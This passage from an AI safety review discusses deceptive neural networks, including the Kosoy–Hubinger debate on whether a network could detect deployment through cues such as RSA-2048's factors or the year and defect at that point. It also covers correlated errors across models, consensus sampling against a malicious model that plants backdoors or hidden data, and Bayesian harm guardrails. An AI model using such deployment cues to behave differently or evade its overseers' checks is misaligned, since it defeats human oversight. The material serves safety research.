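Kosoy thought that the designers could test for this by running the network in each of n artificial worlds for as long as it will be in use, which would lower the chance of failure to roughly 1/n. Hubinger answered that a deceptive network could wait for a sign that it is no longer in training. One such sign would be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers chose because it is hard to factor. Text from the internet would also reveal the year.

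But Kosoy's network would be trained only on artificial worlds, with no internet text. If the real world is another draw from the same prior, nothing distinguishes training from use. Hubinger expected a network trained this way to be too weak to compete, because successful designs exploit patterns that are common in our world. Further training on real data would override whatever the network had learned from artificial worlds. Kosoy suggested building any such patterns from our world into the prior.

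They eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability, which would have to hold in a demanding form here. If the real world has a prior weight of one in 2^100 and the network fails only there, a test on a billion artificial worlds would almost certainly miss the failure. The designers would need either a vastly larger test or some reason to think that failures are not concentrated on worlds like ours.

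### Could the knowledge behind a lie be put to use?

Kosoy also argued that a safe predictor should be no harder to find than a malign one. Suppose training produces a system containing a malign mind that predicts well and then lies. The mind knows its prediction is false, so the system contains that knowledge. Another system could form beliefs in the same way but abstain whenever they are too uncertain. Kosoy reasoned that training powerful enough to find the first system should also be able to find the second.

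Hubinger objected that the weights need not contain the knowledge in a form that could be copied. They might contain only a general instruction to think of a good strategy for some goal and follow it, and the idea of deceiving the designers would arise when the network runs. Kosoy replied that the safe system could do the same, with an instruction to think of a good strategy for scoring well on the abstention reward.

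Hubinger then argued that training is more likely to find a deceptive network than an honest one. A deceptive network can perform well in training with almost any goal, because nearly every goal gives it a reason to cooperate until training ends. An honest network has to contain the designers' full goal, which may be complicated. Kosoy answered that the abstention reward is simple, and that deception does not benefit the network if it cannot tell training from use.

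Kosoy makes a good case that if there is a short program for a malign predictor, there is also one for a safe predictor. This does not settle which one SGD would find because, as Hubinger points out, there are many malign goals for every correct one.

### Do different networks make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) have since measured, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This supports Hubinger's expectation and suggests that buying networks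 from several developers would only partly help.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the usual formula for the effect of correlation on voting. The combined vote of N voters with pairwise correlation ρ is as reliable as the vote of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred networks are about as reliable as 3.3 independent ones, and adding more hardly changes this.

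A consensus learner needs only one model to disagree when the others are wrong, rather than a majority to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a learner that answered only when all 15 agreed could have been wrong on at most 1.6 per cent. It would also have abstained whenever even one model made a mistake that the others didn't.

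Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. They compared the models' written answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 13.3 per cent of the time when judged by their answers and 9.1 per cent when judged by the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were no less correlated.

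If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of false claims would both be wrong on 4 per cent if their errors were independent, and on 8.8 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other type, shared errors rose slightly.

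Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models each claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. A competent malign model would lie consistently, so this check would not catch it.

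They then trained a detector on the models' internal activity to pick out shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. Given one shared error and one claim that both models correctly accepted, the detector ranked the error as more suspicious about 82 per cent of the time. This fell to between 64 and 66 per cent on unfamiliar sets of claims, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Choosing models for their differences can still help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per hundred. On Humanity's Last Exam, an especially hard test, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per hundred and left 5.5 more questions unanswered,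 an exchange a safety designer would accept. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example of a question that a mixed group averaging 72 per cent accuracy gets right and a group averaging 81 per cent gets wrong, because nearly all the second group's members come from one model family and share the error.

The models in these experiments made ordinary mistakes, not strategically timed ones. The results are therefore evidence about how much independence a group of networks offers, but not about whether the group would withstand an attack.

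### Consensus sampling with two models

Consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues' method for combining models when some may be malicious, suits neural networks because most language models can compute the probability of an output. In the simplest case, there are two models and at least one is safe.

Suppose a user asks for a program. Both models might write harmless program X, harmless program Y, or a program with a hidden backdoor.

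| Output | Honest model | Malicious model | Lower of the two | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Program Y | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Backdoor | 0.000001 | 0.6 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |

The sampler draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the lower of the two models' probabilities for that output divided by their average. For X this is 0.3/0.45, or 0.67. Each attempt therefore returns X with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.1, and otherwise the sampler tries again.

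The lower probabilities add up to about 0.4. This sum, Z, is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the chance of abstaining after R attempts is (1 − Z)^R, or about 8 per cent for five attempts. The backdoor gets through about 2.3 times in a million, within the guaranteed limit of five times the honest model's risk.

The malicious model still has some influence. When the sampler answers, it gives X 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the honest model. Kalai and colleagues prove that the unsafe models can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each answer, which is about 2.6 bits here. The malicious model can also force the sampler to abstain by putting all its probability on the backdoor.

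The safe models can rule out forced abstention only if they are a majority and overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, which is 35 per cent for ten attempts. More attempts reduce this chance further, but they also loosen the limit on risk.

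Overlap is hard to get in long texts. Suppose two harmless models differ only in a stylistic choice between two options. One model uses the first option 60 per cent of the time, and the other uses it 40 per cent of the time. They overlap by 80 per cent on a single choice, but by only about 4 per cent over 100 independent choices. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model may match the style of the text so far, which would slow the decline. They suggest using the method for yes-or-no questions and other narrow answers, or having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final answer.

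One experiment tested consensus sampling on the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. Two of three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in pictures that looked equally ordinary. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The third gave all its probability to its own picture, which made it easy to reject.

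Like the sampler, the pessimistic imitator relies on the lowest probability, but it asks its demonstrator instead of trying again, and the answer can eliminate a wrong model. The sampler learns nothing when it abstains, so a malicious model can disrupt it forever. The sampler also has no protection if all its models are unsafe on the same prompt, which could easily happen if they came from the same training method.

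### Bounding the chance of harm

A network could instead act as a guardrail that estimates whether a proposed action will cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives bounds on the probability of harm for this purpose. The bounds all use the most pessimistic plausible theory but define "plausible" differently.

The first bound assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then adopts the theory with the largest product. After enough data, this theory never underestimates the true probability of harm. The assumption excludes hypotheses whose predictions change on a particular date, because each theory must assign the same distribution to every observation.

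The second bound drops the assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never more than the largest such product divided by both δ and the true theory's prior weight. If that weight is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the divisor is 0.00001, so the bound is usually above 1 and useless. The third bound, based on the pessimistic imitator's top set, avoids this division.

A test used a slot machine with ten arms that exploded if it paid out too much. A hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values determined the average payouts, so there were 1,024 theories, few enough to track exactly. An agent played 10,000 games of up to 25 turns. With a small α, and therefore a large top set, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With a large α, the machine often exploded. In between, the guardrail did about as well as simply averaging the theories. To guarantee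 the bound with 99 per cent probability, α would have to be below about one in 100,000, which is at the cautious end of the range. This result is discouraging because the problem was easy, with the true theory always on the list.

The top set does help with tampering. Suppose the harm signal means that harm has occurred under one theory, and only that someone has recorded harm under another. The two theories make identical predictions until the recording fails, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

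A real guardrail would have to use a network to estimate these probabilities, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists this among its open problems, along with the computation needed to search for a cautious theory every time the agent acts.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Some of the same researchers have since proposed Scientist AI, a system that models the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it to check the actions of other AI systems and reject those with too high a probability of harm. Scientist AI would also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because probabilities that depend on such a premise are unreliable.

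Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train one predictor to approximate a Bayesian learner's beliefs about statements in ordinary language. The training data would distinguish "somebody wrote that X" from "X is true", so the predictor would treat people's goals and lies as facts to explain rather than examples to copy. A guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that giving it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with staying silent.

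Training would use a fixed set of data, and nobody would reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, because of what its answers caused. Hubinger's worry was that a network might end up with goals anyway. Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group all possible predictors by their training loss, a measure of how far they are from the ideal. The chance is at most the product of two numbers:

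- the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, before training;
- the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction.

If the fraction were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the chance would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues measure neither number. They argue that the fraction is small because a major catastrophe requires many coordinated errors, which would rarely arise by accident. They expect training to increase it by only a small factor because nothing in the training rewards those errors.

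The first argument is the weaker one if malign hypotheses are as simple as Christiano believes. Coordinated errors are rare among predictors whose errors are random, but a single short program containing an agent can generate thousands of them, and networks seem to favor simple programs. The bound also doesn't cover disasters that need only one modest error. It measures safety relative to the ideal learner's own beliefs, so if that learner's prior is malign, a predictor that copies it perfectly may be malign too.
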